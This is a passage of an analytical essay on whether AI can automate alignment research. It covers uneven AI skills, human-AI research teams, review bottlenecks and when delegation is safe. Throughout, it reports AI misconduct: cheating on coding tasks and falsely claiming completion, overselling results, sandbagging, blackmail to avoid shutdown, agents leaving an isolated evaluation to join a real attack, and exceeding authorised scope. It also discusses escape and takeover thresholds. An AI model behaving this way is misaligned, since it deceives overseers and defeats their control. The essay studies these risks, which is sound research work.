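The critic had a good answer, however, which was that people can usually check an AI's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but can't easily confirm that nothing is missing when the AI says the paper looks fine. Carlsmith's general reply to such worries is that companies face the same problems in other research, and so have a strong reason to solve them. Another participant suggested a lower bar, that an AI need only be about as good as human researchers at raising important doubts. Leike's method of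 planting flaws and counting how many an AI finds could test that, at least for the kinds of flaws people know how to plant.

An example from the April study supports the critic. In mathematics and coding, the agents found methods that scored well by exploiting patterns in the data and ignoring the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had set aside test questions of a different kind to catch such shortcuts, but the shortcuts worked on those questions too. The methods looked successful on every measure, so people had to recognise that a high PGR no longer measured what they had designed it to measure. They switched to the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game.

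Carlsmith's categories still hold despite this objection, since some claims are much easier to check than others. But the objection gives developers less reason to hope that training an AI on scored experiments alone would produce a good empirical scientist. The AI would also need to notice when the score was wrong, which the score doesn't reward.

### What the scores miss

Even an honest score may have little to do with the most important danger, which is that reviewers miss an AI's mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that when AI is trained on human approval, its mistakes become concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly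 describes models overselling their work and playing down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

A safety assessment can also be wrong even if every experiment in it is sound. Suppose that developers run five tests, each of which would miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises all five as tests and behaves well for that reason, the chance that it passes them all is at least 5%, more than 150 times higher. No individual result would show which of these estimates is closer to the truth. Researchers would have to judge how likely the tests are to share a weakness, and that judgment is fuzzy.

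Leike is more hopeful about automating alignment research. He admits in *Alignment is not solved* that his colleagues made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, and guesses that reasoning didn't help on the tasks for which they had correct answers. But he doesn't think this has to block automation, because researchers can already measure progress in many areas. They use performance gap recovered (PGR) for scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training, automated audits for how well a commercial model behaves, and automated attacks for whether safeguards would contain a misaligned model. Where no such measure exists, he suggests researchers could write a detailed marking scheme, let AI try to beat it, and keep revising it until the only way to score well is to produce something interesting.

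The August study supports him on the first point, because much useful alignment work turned out to be measurable. But researchers can calculate PGR only if they have the correct labels, so they can use it to study oversight only on questions they can already answer. A benchmark covers only failures that somebody has thought of. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so agents couldn't test hundreds of remedies in half an hour each, and safety could improve more slowly than capability.

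Leike also recognises the larger problem. Today people can read what models write and see whether a score is misleading. He expects that once they no longer understand what a model is doing, they will be trying to raise a score on a test they can't inspect and don't fully trust. Making more of alignment research measurable therefore postpones the need for fuzzy judgment and could produce a lot of useful work in the meantime, but the ability of the people revising the marking schemes will limit how good those schemes are.

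### What a gap between the kinds would mean

By late 2026, the same family of AI systems could plausibly compare differently with human researchers on each kind of alignment research. AI is probably superhuman at finding proofs, if most of the recent results in mathematics hold up. It can beat experienced researchers' first ideas on well-defined training problems, but it has not yet shown that it can carry out an open-ended empirical project to a publishable standard.

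Conceptual research is even harder to assess because there is no agreed way to tell whether AI has reached human level at it. The researchers whom Baig and colleagues recruited had low agreement with one another, which suggests that expert opinion alone would not settle the question. Coding tests can show when AI passed human level, sometimes to within a few months, but AI could pass it in conceptual research without anyone being able to say when.

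This matters less for Carlsmith's two steps than it might seem. Unlike his alignment MVP, the AI in his first step needs to do only the work that people can check, so it could do its job while being far above human level at experiments and well below it at philosophy. The plan is necessary because there is a gap between the kinds of research.

Treating success in one kind of alignment research as evidence of ability in another is dangerous, and it is the sort of inference that Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against. An AI that closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking benchmarks might not be comparably skilled at judging whether those benchmarks capture the reward hacking that a superintelligence would attempt. A company that called it a "human-level alignment researcher" because of its benchmark results would be claiming that it had the second skill after testing only the first.

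## Human-AI research teams

An AI that is very good at running experiments but poor at judging them can still do useful alignment research if people do the judging. A team that divided the work this way could reach the level of a top researcher before any AI could do so alone. Toner calls such teams "centaurs" and thinks they may remain important for quite a long time, because people can compensate for AI's weaknesses.

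The idea works only if people know what the AI does badly, if they are good at exactly those things, and if handing work back and forth takes less effort than it saves.

### Filling the gaps

Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the phrase "jagged frontier", describes a case that meets all three in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post on his blog One Useful Thing. Researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical studies on a question. This took two days, and they estimated it would have taken people about twelve work-years. The AI was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email a study's authors for unpublished data. Everybody knew about this gap, any competent reviewer could fill it, and doing so took little time compared with twelve work-years.

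Mollick also warns that such gaps can close suddenly. When one weakness holds back a whole system, AI companies concentrate on it, and AI takes over work that only people could do before. A team therefore has to reassess which work needs people with each new model. In June 2026 he wrote in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* that his 2024 book had described a world with people at the centre and chatbots helping them. His new book is about working with AI that is "sometimes, but not always, better than you".

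In a 2023 proposal called cyborgism, people permanently choose the goals and direct the research, while AI models act as specialised tools that extend their thinking. Its supporters favour this partly for safety, because a model that never has to pursue a research project by itself needs less of the independent planning that could make it dangerous. One objection is that aligning superintelligence in time may require research to go 10 to 100 times faster, while people who direct every step might speed it up only 1.5 to 4 times. By the speed-up formula, people who keep a tenth of the work themselves can't get more than a tenfold gain.

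How much human direction helps is also uncertain. Anthropic's two experiments with automated alignment researchers seemed to give conflicting results on this, but both used automatic scoring. Human direction probably matters more in open-ended projects, where agents have done much worse.

### Whether teams beat the better partner

Many experiments have tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 of them. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Both reviews express differences in units of standard deviation.

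| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helps people, but a human-AI team does worse than the better of the two would alone. The second row of the 2026 review is less certain than the first because only 171 of the review's 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

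The average in the 2024 review combines two opposite results. Teams beat both members by 0.46 when the person was the stronger of the two, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was stronger. One set of experiments shows both patterns. People identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

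However, most of these experiments are a poor test of the centaur idea. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is closer to getting a second opinion than to dividing a job. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. The 2026 review found better results where people and AI divided some of the labour, but it treats this as a hypothesis for future experiments because those studies may have differed in other ways.

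Giving a person the final say can improve results. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with help from a conventional algorithm and a language model. They did about 10% better than either people or the language model did with only the algorithm.

### Knowing which answer to trust

The evidence closest to supervising AI comes from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 3,957 questions from tasks such as spotting deception by a model or an unsafe plan by an agent, and had 416 online workers answer them. Groups of three workers, deciding each answer by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

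People and Sonnet made different mistakes. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always picking the better of the two answers would have scored 78%. Shi and colleagues tried to capture some of this gain with rules that chose between the answers based on how confident each side was. Across 260 combinations of methods and data, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

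The result shows how hard the first condition is to meet. To benefit, a team has to know which of its AI's hundred verdicts on deception are wrong, not just that the AI is weak at detecting deception.

Showing workers the AI's suggestions made their answers more like the AI's, and so made them less able to correct its mistakes. In one version, workers saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short argument for each. Their accuracy rose on the questions that Sonnet got right by itself, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong. Their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%.

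The participants were online workers rather than alignment researchers, and Shi and colleagues caution that they can't be sure the assistance caused the change. An expert might be better at resisting a bad suggestion. Still, this is the kind of overtrust that would do the most harm in alignment research, and a laboratory that looked only at overall accuracy would miss it.

### Review as a bottleneck

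The third condition concerns time, and people are bad at judging whether a team meets it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers worked on large projects they had known for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

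That trial used models from early 2025, so its result is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 but concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured benefit too low. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, although the new data are "only very weak evidence" of how much.

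*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence over a longer period. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. They measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their early-2025 level. After comparing developers with their own earlier output and removing company-wide trends, the researchers attributed a smaller gain, about 1.46 times, to AI.

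Review did not keep up. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total also tripled, these figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Similarly, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that outside companies, 79% of accepted open-source changes that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

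Developers at the company reversed no larger a share of changes than before, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, though not against slower damage. This is mildly reassuring for software, where bad code often breaks something and has to be fixed. It is less reassuring for research, because a badly designed experiment can run without errors and produce a wrong number that nobody has any reason to question.

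AI companies are moving in the same direction. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that the volume of AI's work could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

### One experiment from start to finish

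Checking an AI agent's work can take as much time as the agent saves, as a hypothetical project shows. A researcher wants to know whether a model behaves worse when it doesn't detect a test. Alone, she would need one day to choose and design the experiment, seven to build and run it, and two to read the results. An AI agent does the seven days' work overnight. She spends half a day writing instructions and a day checking the agent's code, so the project takes four and a half days of her time instead of ten. If she had to work through every line to be sure of the code, checking could take six and a half days, and she would save no time.

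The experiment needs one version that looks like a test and one that doesn't. To make the second, the agent deletes the sentence that announces an evaluation but leaves a folder named "eval_scenarios" where the model can see it. The model recognises both versions as tests and behaves well in both. The agent then gives the false reassurance that suspecting a test makes no difference to the model's behaviour.

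If the researcher reads the agent's clear, plausible summary first, she then reads the conversations with its conclusion in mind and trusts it too much. The online workers in Shi and colleagues' study had a similar problem. On a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of those who chose a suggestion picked the right one. The researcher would do better to write down what she expects and read some raw conversations before she opens the summary.

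Fatigue becomes a factor because checking and reading, which used to take a fifth of her time, now take two thirds. Christian Catalini of MIT argues that AI can produce complex work at almost no cost, while biology fixes the time a person needs to check it (summarised in MIT Sloan, 2026). The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company may come from overloaded reviewers, although those data can't distinguish tiredness from lack of time or from justified confidence in the code.

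Loss of skill comes last and is the hardest to notice. She might think to check the folder names because she once made the same mistake herself, while a younger colleague who has only directed agents might not. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Catalini sees the same danger for whole professions, because companies that automate entry-level work may lose their supply of future experts, though he adds that AI could also train those experts faster.

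Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. In a working year of 250 days, the researcher could finish 25 experiments alone or about 55 with the agent. Suppose one experiment in five has a serious flaw and she catches 80% of the flaws, with or without the agent. Then 4% of her finished experiments are wrong. But if working with the agent lowers her chance of catching a flaw by the same proportion as in Shi and colleagues' study, she catches only 45%, and 11% of her results are wrong, almost three times the rate when she works alone.

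Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to protect the human side of the team. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without AI help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. An older experiment they cite found that people check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision, so the prospect of an audit might help by itself. An audit would show whether the researcher understood her experiment, but she could explain the design well and still not have thought of the folder name.

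### Whether the team is "human-level"

A team made up of an expert researcher and an AI agent will do expert-level work unless the agent makes the researcher worse, so calling the team a human-level alignment researcher gives almost no information. The label also leaves out the main limit on growth, which is the researcher's time. And the team could stop qualifying without any change in the agent, if the researcher left or let her skills decline. It is more informative to report how many hours of expert time each finding takes and how many errors the team misses.

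The team also changes as AI improves at the tasks people kept. For example, a person might review an AI's answers to yes-or-no questions, correcting half of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturning 5% of the right ones.

| AI alone is right | Team is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 92.8% |
| 99% | 94.6% |

The person is equally skilled in every row. She helps a great deal when the AI's accuracy is low, but once it is right more than about 91% of the time, she introduces more errors than she corrects. In practice this would probably happen at a lower accuracy, because the AI's remaining mistakes are likely to be the hard ones, and she would catch fewer of them.

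A laboratory could respond by changing what she can do instead of removing her. If she can only send an answer back for another test, not replace it with her own, her false alarms slow the work but don't make it less accurate. Average accuracy may also be the wrong standard. Vaccaro and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that people can be worth keeping when they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even if the AI is more accurate overall. Sabotage by a misaligned agent would be that kind of error. This is partly why Toner considers lasting centaurs a good sign for AI control, a family of methods for getting useful work from AI systems that may not be aligned.

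A person who checks an AI needs to stay independent of it. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided groups recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, while groups with AI assistance recognised 81% to 85%.

The 91% point is much easier to find in a table than in a laboratory. Finding out which partner is weaker requires scoring each of them alone, and people would keep the task of research judgment longest because nobody can score it well. A team could therefore pass the point at which its human expert does more harm than good, and neither she nor her employer would be able to tell.

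## Whether bootstrapping needs a human-level stage

Bootstrapping needs a period during which one AI system meets four conditions:

1. Usefulness: it is good enough at alignment research to make a real difference.
2. Checking: people can still tell whether its work is sound.
3. Safety: it can't yet do great harm, or isn't inclined to.
4. Timing: it finishes the work before developers need it to align the next system.

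An AI with uneven skills could become dangerous, or too hard for people to follow, before it is useful as an alignment researcher. Its weakest necessary skill limits how useful it is alone, its strongest skills affect whether people can follow its work, and a few skills, such as hacking and persuasion, largely determine how dangerous it is. A human-level stage is appealing because a single level of ability seems to make an AI useful, checkable and safe at the same time. An AI as capable as a good researcher could do the work, another researcher could follow it, and a laboratory could contain the AI about as well as it could contain a person.

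### The case that the period never comes

*If anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes them as writing that the AI needed to align superintelligence would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". They think a merely human-level AI couldn't solve the problem, because solving it takes something smarter than humanity's geniuses.

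Rogero (2025), in *We won’t get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, gives a reason why a useful AI might also be dangerous. Any set of instructions contains conflicts, so a capable AI has to learn to reconcile competing aims. If it also spends the equivalent of years studying what motivates AI systems, it will probably examine itself and notice where its goals differ from its developers'. Rogero doubts that any level of ability is enough to solve alignment but too low for a successful rebellion. If such a level exists, he expects the leading companies to go straight past it.

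Neither argument depends on jaggedness, but jaggedness makes both more worrying. AI has already out-persuaded champion debaters in text conversations and may be superhuman at finding security flaws, while researchers still dispute how good its research judgment is. Dangerous skills could therefore arrive before good research judgment, even if aligning superintelligence requires no more than human ability.

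Scott Alexander is more hopeful in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He considers "the dumbest AI that can solve the alignment problem", which might be no smarter than the best human researchers, because a company could run millions of copies to do centuries' worth of human work. This AI would have to arrive before the point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given companies' current safety efforts, he thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate people. He would raise that to 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage.

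Alexander also acknowledges that AI could reach the point of no return before it can do useful alignment research. Alignment is partly philosophical and unlike the profitable, data-rich tasks that companies train AI to do, so AI may be slower to become good at it. He thinks the easiest route to the point of no return is superhuman persuasion, which might come before general superintelligence. He gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point of no return, and a 50% chance that less than ten years will. If alignment research is among the remaining 10% of jobs, some of that time will pass before AI can do it usefully.

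Some invented dates make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose AI becomes useful enough in month 12 and dangerous in month 20, and people lose the ability to check its work in month 26. The safe and useful period then lasts eight months:

length = (the earlier of the danger date and the checking date) − usefulness date

If research judgment takes ten months longer to develop, the AI becomes useful in month 22, two months after it becomes dangerous, and there is no such period. The formula doesn't include an overall level of ability, so the AI could be superhuman at translation from the beginning without changing any of the dates.

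### How much the AI has to do

When an AI becomes useful depends on how much of the research it has to do. Yudkowsky, Soares and Rogero imagine an AI that solves the alignment problem more or less by itself. If people make the judgments the AI is bad at, it becomes useful much sooner. The agents in Anthropic's two experiments already found training methods that worked.

The researcher whose thought experiment Rogero criticised took roughly this position in a reply. He agreed that AI too weak to rebel couldn't take over safety research completely, since an AI that people relied on for all of it could seize control almost by definition. But he argued that weaker AI could still do a lot of helpful work under close control. People could use that work to align systems just capable enough to take over the rest of the research.

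He also thought AI would probably acquire all the required skills before it became wildly superhuman in general, especially if developers worked on the skills that lagged. He was assuming that the first skill's lead over the last is small, and the size of that lead is decisive in the overlap model. Nobody has measured it for research judgment.

The AI is also useful only if it tries. Alexander worries that a misaligned AI might sandbag by pretending to work on alignment while failing on purpose. But he argues that such an AI has its own alignment problem, because it would want its successor to share its goals. It would therefore have to do good research in secret while showing people fake results, which is harder than doing bad work and might be easier to catch. This is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that the AI expects to influence its successor, and an AI that doesn't could just do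 bad work.

### Comparing research skill with dangerous skills

Leike suggested to Filan comparing a model's dangerous skills with its usefulness for research. This amounts to estimating two of the invented dates, when AI becomes dangerous and when it becomes useful. Developers would not need to know AI's overall level.

That seems right about what matters, but the comparison is hard to make. A model that passes 70% of hacking tests and 40% of research tests isn't necessarily more dangerous than useful, because the two percentages have no common scale. Developers have to decide what score on each would matter. The score at which a model becomes dangerous depends on its surroundings, since a model that could escape from one laboratory might fail at another with better security. A company can therefore lengthen the safe period by improving its security, without changing the model. It is harder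 to decide what research score would matter, because tests of research judgment mostly lack the clear outcomes that hacking tests have. A company might know quite precisely that a model was becoming dangerous but have only a vague idea of whether it was useful enough to justify the risk.

Leike also thought that an AI could give useful research help without pursuing long-run goals, which would be dangerous. A system that reads a finished paper and suggests the next experiment only has to write about a page of good text. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment well requires thinking about the whole goal of aligning superintelligence. Leike replied that developers could describe the goal in the model's instructions and have people rate each suggestion, so training would never reward the model for carrying out a plan over years. He accepted that this might produce a less capable researcher,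 but said that an automated alignment researcher, unlike a chatbot, doesn't have to compete for customers.

The companies did not build a separate, less ambitious system of this kind. The agents in Anthropic's experiments worked on their projects for days, and they ran on its commercial Claude models, which do have to compete. The alignment researcher therefore has the same capacity for long-run planning that customers pay for.

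This puts more weight on the AI's inclinations. *Success without dignity* considers it plausible that aligning "human-level-ish" AI will be easy or even trivial, but also that it will be "fiendishly hard". Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, gives reason to lean towards easy. It reports that fairly simple additions to training had cut one kind of misbehaviour by AI agents to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

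The following summer was less encouraging. METR reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated for a cyber evaluation, had joined a real attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the evaluation scored them. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

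These incidents are evidence that AI can break through real security before it can do open-ended research to a publishable standard, which is the order the critics feared. They are weaker evidence that the safe period is over, because people discovered what the agents had done and stopped them, and an attack on one company falls far short of an attempt to take control of the world. But a company can no longer assume that an AI will stay within bounds just because it is a research assistant.

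Good behaviour so far may also be a poor guide to later behaviour. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it can then do many more things, including hide what it is doing. A system with uneven abilities would cross that threshold in one area at a time. Years of good behaviour by models that couldn't hack well would be weak evidence about the first model that could, even if that model was barely more capable overall than the earlier ones.

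### Whether people can read the work

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does because "it's our domain of expertise after all". This relies on the AI being no better at the research than people are. But if the AI's research skills are uneven, it will already be far better than people at some of them when its weakest reaches human level.

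To check a project, a reader has to be sure of every step that matters. Suppose an agent proposes an ordinary experiment, rewrites the training code in a way no engineer on the team would have thought of, and draws an ordinary conclusion. The team can follow the proposal and the conclusion, but a mistake in the code could make the conclusion false.

AI tends to be furthest ahead of people in skills that a program can score, so its work in those skills can often be checked without a person who understands it. A team that doesn't understand new code can run it alongside the old code and compare the results, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean. On Karpathy's account, AI is ahead in these skills because developers trained them with the same kind of automatic check. At most of the steps that need a human reader, such as choosing an experiment and interpreting the result, AI is level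 with people or behind. An AI researcher with uneven skills might therefore be easier to check than one with even skills and the same average ability.

That works only if people can separate the steps a program can check from the steps that take judgment. A commenter on Leike's essay argues that they can't, because even clear-cut work such as writing a program involves small judgments throughout, too many to double-check. The commenter also expects such judgments to become less reliable as AI moves beyond human ability. Models can learn to explain a proof from the many explanations people have written for one another. But people can't provide examples of work that no human can do, so training has to rely more on which answers people happen to prefer.

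AI became more persuasive than people without a program to score persuasion, which also doesn't fit the hopeful picture. A supervisor might follow every step of a report and still accept a weak argument because the AI worded it persuasively.

Leike's argument probably holds for a researcher whose judgment is about as good as its readers', as long as those readers have time to read its work and automatic checks cover the parts they can't follow. It doesn't extend to a researcher with much better judgment, and Leike doesn't claim that it does. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models think far better than people do.

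### Arriving in time for the successor

An automated researcher is useful for bootstrapping only if it finishes its alignment work before a more capable model is ready. Leike acknowledged to Filan that a system good enough to do alignment research could also help build that model. But he expected the large training run to take a few months, which would give developers time to use the automated researcher before the new model was ready.

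*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* predicts no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert-level AI research by itself and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents, because both AI's skills and its adoption by businesses are uneven. If so, automated researchers would be looking for ways to make agents safe while companies were already using those agents widely.

Alignment work may also make the successor arrive sooner. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people direct AI probably also helps them make it more capable, and that a real science of AI would make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. Uneven skills make this worse if AI becomes good at engineering before it develops good judgment, since engineering alone can make AI much more capable.

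The alignment methods also have to work on the successor. An early critic of OpenAI's plan argued that a system with an IQ of 100 might be able to align one with an IQ of 102, but not one with an IQ of 200. When skills are uneven, a successor can be slightly better on average but far better at one skill, as the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. Even two models as close in general ability as those in Anthropic's August study could differ greatly in hacking or deception.

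Soares fears a more extreme version, which he calls the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities start to carry over to many new areas but its alignment does not. He compares this with human history. People gained much of their ability from culture and textbooks rather than from their genes, and they later invented birth control, which works against the reproduction that evolution had selected for. If an AI similarly gained most of its ability outside the training that its developers control, alignment methods that had worked on every earlier model could fail at once.

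Others think developers will get more than one chance. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, argues in Transformer that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because progress has been very smooth and no new model will have a decisive advantage. The successive Claude models that Leike describes support this. But smooth progress in models that people can still understand is weak evidence about the first model they can't understand, which must be aligned for bootstrapping to work.

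### Changing the order

Developers can influence the order in which AI gains skills. Toner advises pushing AI's alignment skills forward now, and gives the same advice for defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks. Carlsmith likewise thinks people should "try extremely hard" to use AI labour to improve society's ability to handle the alignment problem.

Leike gave Filan a more specific version. He divided alignment research into ordinary machine learning engineering, which he expected the whole industry to automate anyway, and everything else, including deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight and what to do after finishing a paper. He thought an alignment team should focus on automating the second group. With the invented dates, if this made AI useful in month 8 instead of month 12, the safe period would grow from eight months to twelve. But an AI that got better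 at choosing alignment experiments would probably also get better at choosing experiments that make AI more capable, which would bring the danger date forward too.

Governments could also slow the development of the dangerous skills. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the AI Futures Project's plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to regulate AI jointly. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, the plan would almost completely stop the growth of AI's cognitive abilities around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks. This policy would create a human-level stage and hold AI there while safety research caught up.

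A slowdown helps only if usefulness already comes before danger or the slowdown creates that order. If everything took twice as long, the eight-month period in the example would become sixteen months. But where danger comes two months before usefulness, it would come four months before. Slower general progress could still reverse that order if the delay in judgment were fixed in calendar time, like some of the leads in the overlap model. *AI 2040 Plan A* describes its plan's aim similarly, as slowing AI only as far as this lets alignment research outpace general AI research.

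The proposed stopping point is also less safe than it sounds. By the time an AI with uneven abilities matched top experts at almost all tasks, it would probably be far better than them at many, perhaps including persuasion and hacking. Pausing there would give people more time to work on alignment, but the system might already be dangerous.

### What still has to be human-level

Neither safety nor timing requires a human-level stage. Safety requires either that the AI's dangerous skills lag behind both its research skill and the laboratory's security, or that the AI isn't inclined to misuse those dangerous skills. Timing requires alignment research to progress fast enough relative to the research that produces the successor. An AI could meet both requirements with some skills far above a person's and others far below.

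An AI has to be at least human-level to be useful only if it must replace experts completely, as in Carlsmith's alignment MVP. If people have to check its work, there is also a limit on how capable it can be, but mainly in judgments that no program can score. When the AI does the research alone and people check it by reading, both limits apply to the same few skills of research judgment, which must be good enough to work without human help but not so good that people can't evaluate them. The plan for full automation therefore needs a human-level stage, but only in judgment and only in the first round. Later systems would have better judgment than people, who would have to rely on earlier AI systems and scalable oversight to check them.

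A stage limited to research judgment is much more likely to occur than one that covers every skill, because an AI improving gradually at a few related skills will probably spend some time near human level in all of them at once. Developers might not notice when the stage began or ended, since these are the skills they find hardest to measure. If people keep making the judgments themselves, the AI doesn't have to reach the minimum.

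## Delegating alignment research task by task

People can keep the hardest judgments for themselves if they hand over research one kind of task at a time. In 2023, Filan asked Leike whether AI would replace the members of OpenAI's alignment team one by one or take over one type of task from the whole team, then the next. Leike expected the latter, with people spending more and more of their time on the remaining tasks.

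Under this approach, a laboratory decides separately whether to give AI each research task, such as writing code or reading results, so nobody has to decide when AI has become a human-level researcher. The laboratory can use a system that is far better than people at one task and far worse at another. Leike wanted AI to do 99% of the tasks eventually, but each handover would be useful by itself.

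Leike also expected to use a general recipe to combine small, self-contained tasks, so that no system would need to pursue a long-run goal. He mentioned OpenAI's work on mathematics, in which people rated every step of a model's solution, giving the model much more detailed feedback than if they had rated only the answer. He thought it was very unclear whether step-by-step training could compete in the long run with training on final results.

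### A test for each task

Whether to hand over a task depends on how good AI is at it, whether anyone can check the result, and what an undetected error would cost. Suppose a person leaves an undetected error in a share p of cases, AI does so in a share q, and each such error costs L. Handing over the task is worthwhile if

saving per task > L × (q − p)

The saving is what remains after the laboratory pays for the AI, for checking its work and for redoing any work that fails the check.

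Whether a task is worth handing to AI depends heavily on the cost of an error, as an example with invented numbers shows. If AI leaves an undetected error in 2% of programs, a person does so in 1%, and each error wastes $20,000 of work, AI's extra errors cost $200 per program, so handing over the coding is worthwhile if it saves more than $200 per program. If AI is also one percentage point more likely than a person to make an undetected error when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and each such error costs $10 billion, its extra errors cost $100 million per decision. If handing over a decision saved $200,000 of senior researchers' time, it would be worthwhile only if AI's error rate were less than 0.002 percentage points higher than a person's. No laboratory makes nearly enough release decisions to measure such a small difference.

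If AI leaves fewer undetected errors than people do, high stakes become a reason to give the task to AI. But nobody can count undetected errors directly, and checking how many planted errors are missed is only an indirect measure. The rule also depends on errors being accidental. A misaligned AI could behave well in ordinary cases and make its errors where they would do the most damage, so a low average error rate would be weak evidence that it is safe to use when the stakes are high.

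The table applies the test to five research tasks as of late 2026.

| Task | Is AI good enough? | Can people check the result? | Cost of an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | Usually | Mostly, by running it | A wasted or misleading experiment |
| Reading transcripts | Probably, for common problems | Partly, by sampling | Misbehaviour that nobody knows about |
| Proposing next experiments | Often enough to help | Only by running them | Small, if people choose |
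| Choosing a research agenda | Nobody has shown it | Perhaps after years | Years of work on the wrong problem |
| Judging whether a system is safe to deploy | Nobody has shown it | Not before it matters | Possibly catastrophic |

Laboratories have already largely handed over the first two. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that people at Anthropic wrote most research code by hand at the start of 2025, and that Claude was writing almost all of it a year later. AI can also help with some of the checking. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. A laboratory could therefore have a second agent rerun every experiment, although this would not fix a badly designed one.

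Researchers search transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, for signs of misbehaviour. Leike said that Claude was doing most of this reading too. People can check its work by reading a random sample of the transcripts it has cleared. If they read 300 and find nothing, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain a problem that a person would notice. But if one transcript in 10,000 contained a serious problem, a sample of 300 would have only about a 3% chance of including one.

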